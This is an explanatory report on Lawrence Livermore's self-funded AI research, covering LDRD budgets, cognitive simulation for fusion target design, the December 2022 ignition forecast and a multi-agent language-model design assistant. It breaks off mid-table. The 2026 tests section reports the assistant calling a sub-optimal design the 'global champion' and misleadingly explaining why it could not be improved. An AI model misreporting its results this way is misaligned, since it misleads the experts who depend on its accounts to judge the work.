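# Lawrence Livermore's LDRD-funded AI research: cognitive simulation and trustworthy machine learning

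## How Livermore funds its own research, and why fusion became the test case

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in California, is one of the US Department of Energy's nuclear-weapons laboratories. Its main job is to keep the country's warheads safe and reliable, and most of its money comes from federal sponsors who choose the work they fund. A small part goes to research that the laboratory chooses itself, through the Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) program.

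One product of that program is cognitive simulation, Livermore's name for methods that combine physics simulation, experimental data and machine learning in one predictive model. Researchers have tried it on drugs, materials and weapons, but its best-known use is in nuclear fusion. They used it to make a forecast days before the December 2022 experiment, the first in a laboratory to release more fusion energy than the laser had delivered.

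### How a project gets LDRD money

Congress established LDRD in 1991. Its purposes, set out in Department of Energy Order 413.2C, include maintaining the laboratories' scientific vitality and supporting risky research that could prove valuable. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Internal Investments*, LDRD pays for work that is too new or too risky for existing programs.

Each year, Livermore's deputy director for science and technology updates an investment strategy, which shapes a call for proposals from the laboratory's own scientists. According to the laboratory's *LDRD FY25 Program Overview*, programmatic and scientific leaders then spend a combined 3,000 hours reviewing the proposals. Livermore calls this peer review, though the reviewers it describes are its own leaders, not outside referees. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department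 of Energy that runs the weapons program, then reviews the funding decisions and must concur, so it can stop projects that Livermore has proposed and ranked.

Livermore spends about 6% of its budget on LDRD, which is the level at which it runs the program, not the legal ceiling set by Congress. The share is slightly lower when measured against everything the laboratory receives. In its investment strategy for 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put total funding for fiscal 2024 at about $3.25 billion, and that year's LDRD money was 5.4% of the total.

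LDRD spent $177 million on 247 projects in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. The 20 largest, called strategic initiatives, are multidisciplinary projects that address problems important to the laboratory's mission. They made up 8% of the projects and received 38% of the money. Each received about $3.4 million for the year on average, roughly six times the average for exploratory research, the most common project type. Rotman and Mosely (2024), in *LDRD FY23 Annual Report*, and Mosley (2025), in *FY24 LDRD Annual Report*, give the corresponding figures for the previous two years.

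| Fiscal year | Projects | Total | Strategic initiatives | Their share of the money | Average per strategic initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 266 | $157 million | 19 | 36% | $3.0 million |
| 2024 | 258 | $176 million | 22 | 39% | $3.1 million |
| 2025 | 247 | $177 million | 20 | 38% | $3.4 million |

(The averages are calculations from rounded shares, so the last digit is soft.)

Livermore does not publish how much of its LDRD funding goes to AI. For fiscal 2025 it sorts projects into four mission areas and seven core competencies, none of which is AI. The closest figure comes from Rotman and Mosely, who put "High-Performance Computing, Simulation, and Data Science" at 15.0% of project cost, or roughly $24 million, in fiscal 2023. This is a poor measure of AI spending because the category includes plenty of computing without machine learning, and some machine learning projects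 fall under other categories. For example, a 2019 strategic initiative that used computer vision and machine learning to improve feedstocks for new materials very likely counts as materials research.

### The cognitive simulation initiative

Cognitive simulation began with project 18-SI-002, the second strategic initiative listed for fiscal year 2018, led by the physicist Brian Spears. In a talk that August, Spears (2018) presented machine learning as a "new pillar" of research, between supercomputer simulation and large experiments and used to compare the two.

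The complaint behind the project was that such comparisons wasted data. An experiment might produce x-ray images, curves over time and dozens of single measurements, but researchers would reduce these to a few numbers before comparing them with a simulation. In *Learning-Based Predictive Models*, the project's final summary, Spears describes neural networks that predict images and single measurements together, so that researchers can compare hundreds or thousands of observable quantities. His team also built software named Merlin to run large batches of simulations, and released an open data set of 100 million simulations with almost 5 billion images.

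The summary includes no budget or dates. Larger LDRD projects last up to three years, and this project's publications stop in 2020, which fits a run from fiscal 2018 to 2020. At the average rates of fiscal 2023 to 2025, three years of a strategic initiative would cost roughly nine or ten million dollars, though this is only a guide to the order of magnitude. LDRD also paid for at least one small follow-up under the same name, number 20-FS-041. In that project, described in *Accelerated and Disaggregated Cognitive Simulation*, Van Essen tried the models on specialized AI hardware from Cerebras and SambaNova.

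Alongside these projects, the laboratory's director set up a Cognitive Simulation "institutional initiative", also under Spears. Despite the similar name, an LDRD strategic initiative is a single research project, while the institutional initiative was an umbrella with money for research, staff and infrastructure. Some of that money could come from the Institutional Scientific Capability Portfolio, a separate internal fund that has a line for such initiatives but does not pay for research. LDRD was therefore one of several sources of funding even within Livermore.

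In *Cognitive Simulation*, Spears (2020) listed ambitions well beyond fusion: biodefense, care of the nuclear stockpile, detecting weapons proliferation and protecting infrastructure. Of the publicly known work in these areas, the biological work is the furthest along. S&TR's *Cognitive Simulation Supercharges Scientific Research* (2022), an article in Livermore's own magazine, describes a team that took antibodies effective against the first SARS virus and used machine learning and simulation to propose mutations that made them work against the virus that causes COVID-19. The Department of Defense later funded a six-year program to develop the platform. Jim Brase, then a deputy associate director for computing, led a separate drug-discovery consortium with the drug company GSK and two other partners. The same article dates cognitive simulation in biology to the 2000s, long before 18-SI-002,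 so the term is now applied to work that began without it.

The initiative probably no longer exists under that name, and its methods most likely continue under a general AI heading. At the start of 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory listed it as one of three current institutional initiatives and mentioned discussions about folding it into a larger one on AI. A year later, *LLNL 2026 Investment Strategy for Science and Technology* (2026) describes the initiative in the past tense (it "aimed to" speed up the use of AI with simulation and data) but the research itself in the present. The laboratory's *Strategic Focus Areas* for LDRD in fiscal 2027 are high-energy-density science, advanced materials and manufacturing, and AI.

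Livermore's LDRD-funded AI research now has a much larger federal counterpart, the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) gives the goal as "the world's most powerful scientific platform", a shared system of AI models, supercomputers and, later, quantum computers for the national laboratories, universities and companies. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. The department chooses these projects, whereas Livermore chooses its own LDRD projects.

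The source of the Genesis money is disputed. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, who heads the mission, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Even if those reports were right, LDRD would be affected only indirectly, if the budget from which Livermore takes its 6% shrank.

### What LDRD paid for, and what it did not

An LDRD team's fusion result depends mostly on resources that already existed outside LDRD. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), the 192-beam laser used for the experiments, belongs to the weapons program's fusion effort. *LLNL FY 2027 Laboratory Tables* (2026), budget tables posted by the watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs, show $433 million for fusion at Livermore and $297 million for weapons computing in what appears to be fiscal 2025. Together, these are about four times LDRD's entire budget for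 all subjects.

The supercomputers have a similar history. Spears told The Next Platform that the graphics processors in Sierra, where his team trained its networks, "were there principally for precision simulation work". Weapons simulation was also the main reason for building El Capitan, Sierra's successor. The list of things that 18-SI-002 produced does not include HYDRA, the Livermore simulation code that supplies most of the training data for the fusion models. LDRD paid for the networks built on these resources, the software to feed them and the people's time.

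Livermore's own measure of LDRD's influence does not make this division. Livermore credits an accomplishment with "LDRD roots" if at least one LDRD project was critical to it, meaning that the accomplishment would not have happened without the project. This is a sensible test of whether LDRD mattered, but it doesn't measure how much, because any number of funders can each be necessary to the same result.

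MFEM, a software library for solving physics equations on supercomputers, shows how difficult it is to divide credit among funders. It grew out of an LDRD project that began in 2009. The weapons-computing program, the Department of Energy's Office of Science and others later supported it, and in 2025 a tsunami simulation that used it won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. LDRD clearly deserves some of the credit for that prize, as do the later funders.

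The measure is even weaker when Livermore applies it to people. The laboratory reports that 97% of the staff members who were elected fellows of the American Physical Society over ten years had early-career LDRD experience. But LDRD supports more than half of the laboratory's postdoctoral researchers, so a successful physicist there would often have had that experience whether or not it helped. The tables also contain at least one error, a count of 19 out of 10 fellows.

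LDRD work contributed to about 60% of the patents issued to the laboratory in fiscal 2025, using about 6% of its budget. But this comparison favors LDRD, because much of the rest of the budget pays for running facilities and maintaining warheads, which nobody expects to produce patents, and many of Livermore's programs do not publish openly.

The laboratory's director, Kimberly Budil, made a narrower and more believable claim about the ignition experiment itself. In her statement for the fiscal 2023 report by Rotman and Mosely, she credited three decades of LDRD at the weapons laboratories with foundational work on making targets, diagnostic instruments and how lasers interact with plasma, but she did not list machine learning.

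### Fusion, and why its simulations need correcting

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Inertial confinement fusion does this by squeezing a small fuel capsule so quickly that the fuel burns before it can fly apart. At NIF the capsule is about two millimeters across and holds deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It sits inside a hohlraum, a hollow metal cylinder open at both ends.

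In an experiment, or shot, the laser beams enter through the ends of the hohlraum and strike its inner walls, which turn the ultraviolet light into x-rays. The x-rays heat the outside of the capsule until it blasts outward, and the recoil drives the fuel inward. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, its nuclei fuse.

Target gain is the yield, or the fusion energy released, divided by the laser energy delivered to the target. Ignition here means a target gain above 1. In August 2021, shot N210808 yielded 1.35 megajoules, about 70% of the laser energy. On December 5, 2022, shot N221204 (numbered for the previous day) yielded 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of about 1.5. Target gain doesn't count the electricity that runs the laser, which is far more than the energy the laser delivers.

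Designers use simulations to choose each shot's capsule thickness, hohlraum shape, and laser pulse timing and energy. The simulations are inaccurate because they approximate physics that would take too much computing to model in full, and they cannot contain physics that nobody knows yet. Experiments that could help correct them are scarce, since every shot takes time on a unique machine and destroys a precision-made target. Even inspecting the capsule shell is slow. An x-ray scanner that Livermore bought recently can examine a whole shell in the time its predecessor needed for 5 to 10% of one.

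Fusion researchers therefore have many somewhat inaccurate simulations and a few accurate experimental results. Cognitive simulation is an attempt to use both. Its basic tool is the neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives, using adjustable weights, and passes the result to the next layer. Training means changing the weights until the network's outputs match known examples.

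The network can be trained on simulations, with the settings of a shot as input and the computed yield, temperature and other results as output. After enough examples, it becomes a surrogate that reproduces the simulation's answers almost instantly, so a designer can explore far more designs than the simulation code, HYDRA, could run. But the surrogate also learns the code's mistakes, so even a perfect one would be only as accurate as HYDRA.

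The researchers use transfer learning to bring in the experiments. They freeze most of the trained weights and retrain the rest on the real shots. Kelli Humbird, a Livermore physicist, explains in S&TR that the large data set teaches the network the general problem and the small one fine-tunes it. If thousands of weights were free to change, the network could match a few dozen shots exactly without learning anything that holds for the next one. With most of the weights frozen, it keeps the general trends from the simulations and learns a correction from the experiments.

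The correction adjusts the answer without identifying the missing physics. It is also based on past shots, so applying it to a design unlike any of them assumes that the simulation will be wrong in much the same way. This is a concern in fusion because the most interesting shots usually go beyond previous ones.

Spears's project summary calls fusion a testbed, and the choice makes sense for a weapons laboratory. Like fusion researchers, warhead designers have rich simulations but few relevant experiments, and the physics of the two fields overlaps. But the United States no longer explodes warheads to test them, so nobody can check a forecast about a whole weapon against a real detonation. At NIF, a team can record its forecast before firing the laser, then compare it with the result.

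## Machine learning in fusion target design, from corrected simulations to AI agents

Transfer learning is simplest when the simulation and the experiment have the same inputs and there are enough similar experiments to learn from, but NIF met neither condition. In 2021, a Livermore team avoided both problems with a network that corrects a simulation's results without using the design that produced them. In 2025, another group at the laboratory used language models to set up and run fusion simulations. The newer system is far more flexible, but its published fusion study used no data from real shots.

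### Correcting a simulation's results

Transfer learning normally starts with a network that predicts a shot's outcome from its design. In *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion*, Humbird, Peterson and colleagues (2021) explain why this works poorly for NIF. Such a network can handle only about ten design settings, because each extra setting greatly increases the number of simulations needed. NIF shots vary in many more than ten settings, and researchers can rarely find more than a dozen shots that differ only in the ten a network covers.

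The simulations and experiments also have different inputs. Designers choose the laser and target settings for an experiment, but Livermore's most detailed simulations model only the capsule, starting from the x-rays that reach it. Researchers take those x-rays from a separate hohlraum simulation and adjust them until the results fit the measurements.

The shots' results are much more alike than their designs, since most campaigns aim for high performance and end up with similar yields and temperatures. The team therefore built a neural network that turns a shot's simulated results into the results NIF would measure. Researchers at another laser, Omega, had already made similar corrections with simple formulas, but a neural network can fit more complicated ones.

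The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the input into a few numbers in a narrow middle layer, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the input from them. The middle layer is too narrow to hold the whole input, so the network has to rely on relationships within the data. If a high yield nearly always comes with a high temperature, for example, the network does not need to store the two separately.

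Here the input is seven measurable results of a shot. Two are the time when fusion peaks, called bang time, and how long the burn lasts. Four are the neutron yield and fuel temperature for each of the deuterium-tritium (DT) and deuterium-deuterium (DD) reactions. The last is the down-scatter ratio, which shows how much dense fuel the neutrons passed through. The encoder has two layers of ten units and compresses the seven numbers to five. The decoder has the same layers in reverse.

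The team first trained the autoencoder on 160,000 two-dimensional HYDRA capsule simulations that Livermore had accumulated over years of research. It learned to reconstruct all seven results, accounting for more than 90% of the variation in each.

The team then simulated 47 real shots from the previous three years, using a one-dimensional hohlraum model that needed little computing power. It fed the simulated results into the encoder as before, but retrained the last two layers of the decoder to output what NIF had measured. To forecast a new shot, a designer would simulate it in the same way and pass the results through the network.

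Humbird and colleagues kept the seven most recent shots for testing. They added the other 40 in the order in which NIF had fired them, restarting from the simulation-only network each time. On the test shots, the average error fell from 110% for the simulation alone to under 7% for the corrected version. They also give the error for each result after retraining on 20 shots:

| Result | Simulation alone | Corrected |
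|---|---|---|
| Bang time | 9% | 4% |
| Burn duration | 50% | 14% |
| DT yield (logarithm) | 73% | 3% |
| DT temperature | 200% | 7% |
| DD yield (logarithm) | 87% | 7% |
| DD temperature | 300% | 7% |
| Down-scatter ratio | 14% | 8% |

(A plain average of these rounded figures is 105% before and 7.1% after, close to the quoted averages.)

About 70% of the improvement comes from correcting the two temperatures, which were roughly three to four times their real values in the simulation. Bang time and the down-scatter ratio were already fairly accurate, and the correction improved them much less.

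### How strong the 2021 result is

The model had very little experimental data. Forty shots with seven results each give 280 measured values, while the two retrained layers have 187 adjustable parameters (10×10+10 in one and 10×7+7 in the other). The error stopped falling after 15 to 20 shots, which provide only 105 to 140 measured values, fewer than the number of adjustable parameters.

The low error on the seven test shots suggests that the network did not simply memorize its training shots. Retraining probably avoided this because it started from the weights learned on simulations and changed them in small steps, at a tenth of the original learning rate. But seven shots are a small test. A 50% error on just one of them would have roughly doubled the average error.

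The starting error of 110% also makes the improvement look larger than it would be in practice, because the team deliberately left out the adjustments that designers normally use to match a simulation to earlier shots. Leaving them out made sense for training, since every shot needed the same uncorrected starting point. But a designer planning a real shot would use a tuned simulation, probably in two dimensions, and Humbird and colleagues do not report how accurate such a simulation would have been.

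They also don't compare their method with simply predicting the average of past shots every time. That might also have been fairly accurate, since their method relies on NIF shots having similar results. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the simulation and how much from the similarity of the shots.

The yield errors are errors in the logarithm of the yield, so the 3% does not mean that the model predicted the yield itself to within 3%. A good NIF shot of the time produced about 10^16 neutrons, which has a base-10 logarithm of 16. If the team used that logarithm, a 3% error would be about 0.5, or a factor of three in the yield. But the simulation's 73% error would then mean a yield wrong by more than eleven orders of magnitude, which is hardly believable, so the team probably used a different scale.

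Humbird and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They think the error levelled off partly because the network was so small and the shots were so alike. They expected better results from two-dimensional hohlraum simulations, x-ray and neutron images, and another 50 to 60 shots not yet included. They also warn that the seven results relate to each other differently in capsule simulations than in hohlraum or three-dimensional ones, so the autoencoder initially learned somewhat inaccurate relationships.

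The result still matters because a single small correction worked across several campaigns with different targets, which earlier models of this kind could not do. But all 47 shots predate N210808, so the paper could not test the correction on a capsule close to ignition. The paper is only loosely linked to LDRD, since Spears, who led the LDRD project on cognitive simulation, is a co-author, but the acknowledgments don't credit LDRD funding.

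For a designer, the point of a better model is to find better designs. Humbird and Peterson (2022), in *Transfer learning driven design optimization for inertial confinement fusion*, tested this in an imaginary campaign. They trained a network on 2,000 HYDRA simulations that varied four laser settings, and created a fake "reality" by randomly distorting HYDRA:

experimental yield = A · HYDRA(B·x) + noise

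Here x is the laser settings, B distorts the inputs and A distorts the output. After each imaginary shot, they retrained the network and used it to choose the next one. Within 20 shots, they found designs with about 90 to 95% of the highest possible yield. The traditional method, which tunes the simulation's laser drive to match past shots, levelled off at 70 to 80%.

In the harder version of the test, a network trained only on the imaginary shots reached about 85% and transfer learning reached 90%, so the 2,000 simulations added only about five percentage points. The test was also favorable, because real physics may differ from HYDRA in ways that no distortion of HYDRA's inputs and outputs can reproduce.

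### The Multi-Agent Design Assistant

Both models depend on large sets of simulations, which take a lot of human work. Someone has to write the input files, submit the jobs to a supercomputer, restart the ones that fail and extract the results. In August 2025 Livermore (LLNL) announced a system that uses language models to do much of this work. Buntz (2025), in *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design*, traces the project to 2019, when a team under the physicist Jon Belof began combining AI with the physics of shock waves.

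The system is called the Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA). Each agent is a language model with a set of tools, meaning programs that it can run. Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, describe five agents:

- The planning agent takes the designer's request and passes work to the others.
- The inverse design agent proposes designs. "Inverse" means that it starts from the desired result and works back to a design.
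- The simulation agent edits the input files for MARBL, a newer Livermore physics code that does the job HYDRA did in the earlier work.
- The job management agent runs the simulations on the supercomputer and collects the results.
- The surrogate agent trains and runs Professor, a neural network that imitates MARBL.

The team found that agents were more reliable when each had a short list of tools than when they could write and run any code. The agents work on El Capitan and on Tuolumne, a smaller machine of the same family.

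In the main fusion example, the designer gave the system a file listing five capsule dimensions (the gas in the center, the ice around it and three layers of shell) and a permitted range for each. About 3,000 one-dimensional MARBL simulations provided the training data for Professor. Training a network of this size takes about an hour on four processors.

The inverse design agent then chose 20 combinations of dimensions, spread across the permitted ranges. For each one, Professor drew a graph of the fuel's temperature and density during the implosion. The agent examined the graphs, explained which changes seemed to help and chose another 20 combinations. Over nine rounds, it tried 180 designs.

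Each graph includes a line called the Meldner curve. Fuel that gets hot and dense enough to cross it should go into runaway burn. In the first round the best design only came close to the line, and by the ninth all 20 designs crossed it. Shachar and colleagues call this simulated ignition. This standard differs from the one used for NIF shots, and they report no target gain for these designs.

They also acknowledge that a conventional optimization program would have succeeded here, which is plausible because the search involved only five numbers and a surrogate that returns results almost instantly. They value the language model for its flexibility. Fusion designers often cannot judge a design by a single score, because the design with the highest predicted yield may fail if the capsule is slightly imperfect. An agent can accept a goal in ordinary words, try several ways of measuring it and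 explain its choices to an expert, who can then redirect it.

A more serious limitation is that the simulations were one-dimensional and weren't corrected with experimental data. A one-dimensional model treats the implosion as perfectly round, so it leaves out the uneven compression and mixing that spoil real shots. The uncorrected simulations in Humbird's study, also one-dimensional, had an average error of 110%. Designs that burn in this study could therefore easily fail at NIF. Because this study uses no experimental data, it also doesn't meet Livermore's definition of cognitive simulation. The team could add a correction like Humbird's, but it would be least reliable for the unfamiliar designs that an agent is supposed to find.

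In a separate demonstration, a designer gave the system a hand-drawn diagram of a capsule and a request in plain English. The language model, an open-source model the team had fine-tuned on MARBL's internal documentation, wrote a complete input file and ran thousands of simulations with variations on the capsule's shape. Belof says that agents could eventually let designers pursue hundreds or thousands of distinct concepts at once, instead of the three or four they pursue now. The published study was much more limited, as it varied the dimensions of one familiar type of capsule.

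LDRD paid for part of this work. Shachar and colleagues acknowledge two LDRD projects, a strategic initiative (21-SI-006) whose number dates it to fiscal 2021 and an exploratory research project (24-ERD-005) from fiscal 2024. LLNL's *LDRD Program Overview FY25* features the assistant as an LDRD accomplishment, but the same article names the funder as Advanced Simulation and Computing, the NNSA program that pays for weapons computing. Most likely LDRD paid for the earlier research and the weapons program paid for much of the later development, but Livermore has not published how the funding was divided.

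### The 2026 tests and the role of people

*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) tests a revised version of the assistant on two instabilities that can ruin a fusion capsule. In the Richtmyer–Meshkov instability, a shock wave turns small ripples between two materials into jets. In the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, a heavy fluid accelerates into a lighter one and the two mix. These problems are simpler than a whole capsule, but they allow a more informative test of the agents.

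The smallest study tried 40 designs in two rounds, using a simpler code named Laghos. The best design scored 10% better than the starting one on a measure that combined low jet growth with high speed. The study took about 40 minutes because each round's 20 simulations ran in parallel. Menon and colleagues estimate that similar work typically takes an expert days, but they did not time anyone.

A second study compared the agents with a standard optimization method. Both searched for the surface shapes that would produce the smallest and then the largest jets, using a surrogate trained on 1,024 MARBL simulations. In all five of its runs, the assistant found the best shape for small jets in fewer than 40 tries, while many of the 100 conventional runs got stuck on worse ones. But the best shape is a flat surface, which has no ripples to grow. A language model may well be able to propose that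 from its training, so this was an easy problem for it.

For large jets, all five runs settled on a good shape that was not the best one. The agent nevertheless called its answer the "global champion" and gave a plausible explanation of why it could not be improved. Menon and colleagues value such explanations because they help experts judge a strategy, but this one would have misled an expert who relied on it. The difference between the two shapes may be small, though, because elsewhere the paper describes the same pattern as the one that produces the largest jets.

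The largest study is the best evidence for the assistant. It used 1,800 MARBL simulations to look for conditions that would reduce Rayleigh–Taylor mixing, with eight continuous variables and two whole-number variables. After 200 initial runs, the two best designs had different whole-number settings. The agent proposed refining each design and also swapping those settings between them to test whether the good results depended on the combination. One of the swaps produced the best design in only 60 runs, with a mixing score of 0.0179. The best initial score was 0.0244, and the lowest score from 1,420 runs of ordinary refinement was 0.0202.

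Menon and colleagues correctly conclude that a standard refinement of the single best initial design would have missed this result. But they did not run another optimization method on the same problem, and some conventional methods also try new combinations of settings. The study shows that an agent can plan a sensible large-scale investigation, but not whether it does so better than existing software.

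People still set the goals, variables and limits, and in the largest study they had to approve each follow-up before the agents could launch it. The team added this requirement after fully autonomous agents wasted computing time on badly planned runs in early experiments. The 2026 agents used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4 models without fine-tuning, so their specialist knowledge came from the instructions and tools the team gave them.

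The assistant has since become more general. LLNL's *MADA Setup Reference Card* (July 2026) describes it as a platform for building custom agents, with public code and a separate collection of reusable tools.

Livermore has not reported firing any of the assistant's designs at NIF. The laser chapter of the laboratory's February 2026 annual report, LLNL's *National Ignition Facility* (2026), credits the assistant with a "novel target design" but describes only simulations. It also covers NIF's record shot of April 2025, which yielded 8.6 megajoules with a target gain of 4.13. That shot reused a design that had previously yielded about 5 megajoules, and Livermore attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery.

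## The forecast of the December 2022 ignition shot

The 2021 autoencoder gave one corrected prediction per shot, which is not enough for a design close to ignition. After N210808 yielded 1.35 megajoules in August 2021, NIF repeated the shot with the same target design, and every repeat yielded less. The capsules had different defects, the laser delivery varied slightly, and the design was extremely sensitive to both. Livermore's cognitive simulation team therefore tried to forecast a range of yields to estimate how likely a new design was to ignite.

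### From past flaws to a range of yields

*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) explains the method. The team started with about 30,000 two-dimensional HYDRA simulations of the capsule, each with a different combination of eight inputs. These inputs represent the ways a real implosion can differ from the intended one. Four describe the x-rays that drive the capsule: the timing of the shocks, the peak power, the length of the pulse and the share of unusually penetrating x-rays. A fifth is the amount of shell material that mixes into the fuel. The last three describe uneven compression, which can push the fuel to one side or squash it out of round.

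The team trained a surrogate on these simulations to predict seven measurable results, including the yield, the temperature, and the shape and sideways speed of the hot fuel.

Most of the flaws are hard to observe during a shot, so the team has to infer them from the results. For instance, a low yield could come from mixing or from uneven compression, but if the hot fuel was also moving sideways, uneven compression is more likely.

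Bayesian inference is a way of doing this with probabilities. It begins with a prior, which says how probable each combination of flaws was before anyone looked at the shot. For each combination, the surrogate predicts what NIF should have measured. Combinations whose predictions come close to the real measurements gain probability, and the others lose it:

p(flaws | measurements) ∝ p(measurements | flaws) × p(flaws)

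The last term is the prior. The left side is the posterior, which usually spreads probability over many combinations rather than giving a single answer.

Trying every combination would take too long, since even ten values for each of eight inputs make 100 million combinations. Markov chain Monte Carlo explores them with a random walk. In its basic form, the walk starts at one combination and proposes a small random change. If the new combination is more probable, the walk moves there. If it is half as probable, the walk moves there half the time. After enough steps, the walk has spent time in each region in proportion to that region's probability. Kustowski and colleagues say that this takes about a million predictions, which is impossible with HYDRA but easy with a surrogate.

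The team then combined its findings for N210808 and its repeats into a single distribution of flaws. The team's slides list three repeats, from October and November 2021. The distribution gives each flaw's average, how much the flaw varies, and which flaws tend to occur together. In Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, Humbird calls it "a distribution of things that go wrong".

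A full description of eight flaws takes 44 numbers (8 averages, 8 spreads and 28 correlations), but four shots with seven results each provide only 28 measurements, so the priors must have supplied much of the information. *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* (Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues, 2023) lists "expert priors" among the things the forecast takes into account. Another team with the same data but different priors could have arrived at different odds.

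The new design, N221204, had a thicker capsule and used 2.05 megajoules of laser energy instead of 1.9, so the old surrogate did not apply to it. The team might have only two weeks before a shot, too little time for another 30,000 simulations. It ran a few dozen instead, at combinations selected by stochastic collocation, which represents a whole distribution with a few well-chosen points. The team then used transfer learning to adapt the old surrogate to the new design. This step used only simulations, whereas the 2021 work had used transfer learning to incorporate experimental data. In the new forecast, the experimental data informed the distribution of flaws.

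Finally, the team passed that distribution through the new surrogate to get a range of yields. The share of those yields above 2.05 megajoules is the probability of ignition. A bell curve fitted to the yields of past shots does not carry over to a new design, though it would have been much easier to produce.

The method assumes that the new design would have the same flaws, to the same degree, as the shots of 2021. This is a big assumption for capsule defects, which differ from one capsule to the next. According to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*, the principal designer, Annie Kritcher, called these defects the "main driver" of performance and said they were harder to model. In the team's simulations, a single input for mixing has to represent most of their effect.

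### The shot and its published odds

FedScoop reports that the shot's designers relied on traditional methods and used machine learning only to predict the result. Kritcher's HYDRA simulations had shown that a thicker capsule would make better use of the extra laser energy and keep the fuel cleaner. The first shot at the higher energy, in September 2022, yielded more than 1 megajoule. Kritcher's team then improved the symmetry of the implosion and passed the new design to the cognitive simulation team.

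That team finished its analysis in late November and showed the results to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. On December 5, NIF delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, which released 3.15 megajoules.

Livermore has since published several different probabilities for this forecast. The best known appear in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The abstract gives the probability only as greater than 70%, while press reports give exact figures.

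| Source | N221204 | Earlier design (N210808) |
|---|---|---|
| LLNL's account of the pre-shot analysis | 50.2% | 17.3% |
| Kustowski and colleagues, November 2023 | 48% | 7% |
| Press reports of the *Science* paper, August 2025 | 74% | 0.5% |

The sources disagree about when the figure rose above 70%. The abstract by Spears and colleagues places that forecast before the experiment. But Humbird told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics raised the figure from 50% to 70%. (Gizmodo calls this an increase in accuracy, but the numbers match the probability of ignition.)

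The evidence closest in time to the shot supports Humbird. Eight days after the shot, the laboratory's director, Kimberly Budil, told reporters that the pre-shot predictions had given a "better than 50% chance" of ignition. A prediction of 74% would also fit her statement, but LLNL's own account describes the odds as "essentially a coin flip". The abstract of *Predicting fusion ignition*, an Imperial College London talk by a member of the team, also gives a probability of around 50%, predicted a week before the shot.

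Most likely, the laboratory's leaders saw a figure of about 50%, and the 74% came from a later version of the model. If so, the 74% is not a forecast in the same sense, because the team changed the physics knowing that the shot had ignited. Those changes may still have improved the model.

The figures for the earlier design changed even more. The new design was about three times as likely to ignite as the earlier one in the pre-shot version, seven times as likely in the 2023 version, and about 150 times as likely in the 2025 version.

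### How much one success can prove

The successful ignition favors the 74% forecast over the 50.2% forecast by a factor of only 0.74/0.502, or about 1.5. It would take eight successes in a row to favor 74% by 20 to 1. A single failure would favor 50.2% by a factor of almost two.

The 2021 shots cannot show which figure for the chance of ignition is right either. None of them ignited, which fits the 0.5% figure best, but the team built the model from those same shots. Even as an independent test, they would have been weak evidence, because the probability of four failures in a row is 98% if the chance of ignition is 0.5% and 47% if it is 17.3%, a difference of only about a factor of two.

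The 50.2% forecast of ignition would have looked about as accurate if the shot had failed. The model's predicted range of yields was more informative, and it was a success because the range could have been far too high or too low. Spears told LLNL that the measured yield fell toward the upper end of the range to which the model gave a 50% probability.

LLNL also says that the model projected a yield two to three times that of N210808, or about 2.7 to 4 megajoules. The measured yield of 3.15 megajoules falls within this range. However, the forecast gave a 50.2% chance of exceeding 2.05 megajoules, so its median was about 2.05 megajoules, only 1.5 times the N210808 yield. The "two to three times" must therefore refer to something other than the median, perhaps the forecast's average or peak.

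It is also unclear how much the machine learning added to what the designers already expected. Spears said Livermore's scientists were "already ramping up for something to happen" because of the higher laser energy and the design changes. A fair comparison would need a probability that the designers wrote down before the shot. The cognitive simulation team did provide a number that later shots could test. Humbird herself said that one good prediction does not validate a model.

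### Later shots and later designs

Kustowski and colleagues say that later shots with the 2.05-megajoule design "validated the predictions". Their slides plot these shots against the forecast but do not give the yields or the number of shots that ignited. If the model is right, about half of the shots should ignite, and about half should fall inside its 50% probability region. If nearly all fell inside, the region would be too large, and if few did, it would be too small. A handful of shots could reveal a large error but could not distinguish a probability of 48% from one of 74%.

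NIF's best-known later results do not fill this gap, because they mostly come from changed designs or from experiments with other purposes. LLNL's annual report of February 2026 gives the yields from 2024 onward:

| Date | Yield (megajoules) | Shot |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.35 | N210808, used to build the model |
| September 2022 | more than 1 | First shot at 2.05 megajoules |
| December 2022 | 3.15 | N221204, forecast in advance |
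| February 2024 | 5.2 | Record until April 2025 |
| April 2025 | 8.6 | Current record, with an improved target design |
| June 2025 | 2.4 | Los Alamos test of a hohlraum with x-ray windows |
| October 2025 | 3.6 | Exposure of plutonium samples to neutrons |

New tests of the 2022 design may have to wait. LLNL found that a source of debris was affecting some of the laser's final optics, and as a precaution it lowered the maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules. NIF cannot repeat N221204 at its original energy until LLNL raises the limit again, which it planned to do as repairs progressed.

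The team has also used the method to compare designs before anyone fires them. Kustowski and colleagues give forecasts for three that NIF had not yet tested, all based on a type of capsule that became available in mid-2023:

| Design | Chance of ignition | Middle half of forecast yields |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 2.8 to 7.3 megajoules |
| B | 93% | 6.0 to 9.9 megajoules |
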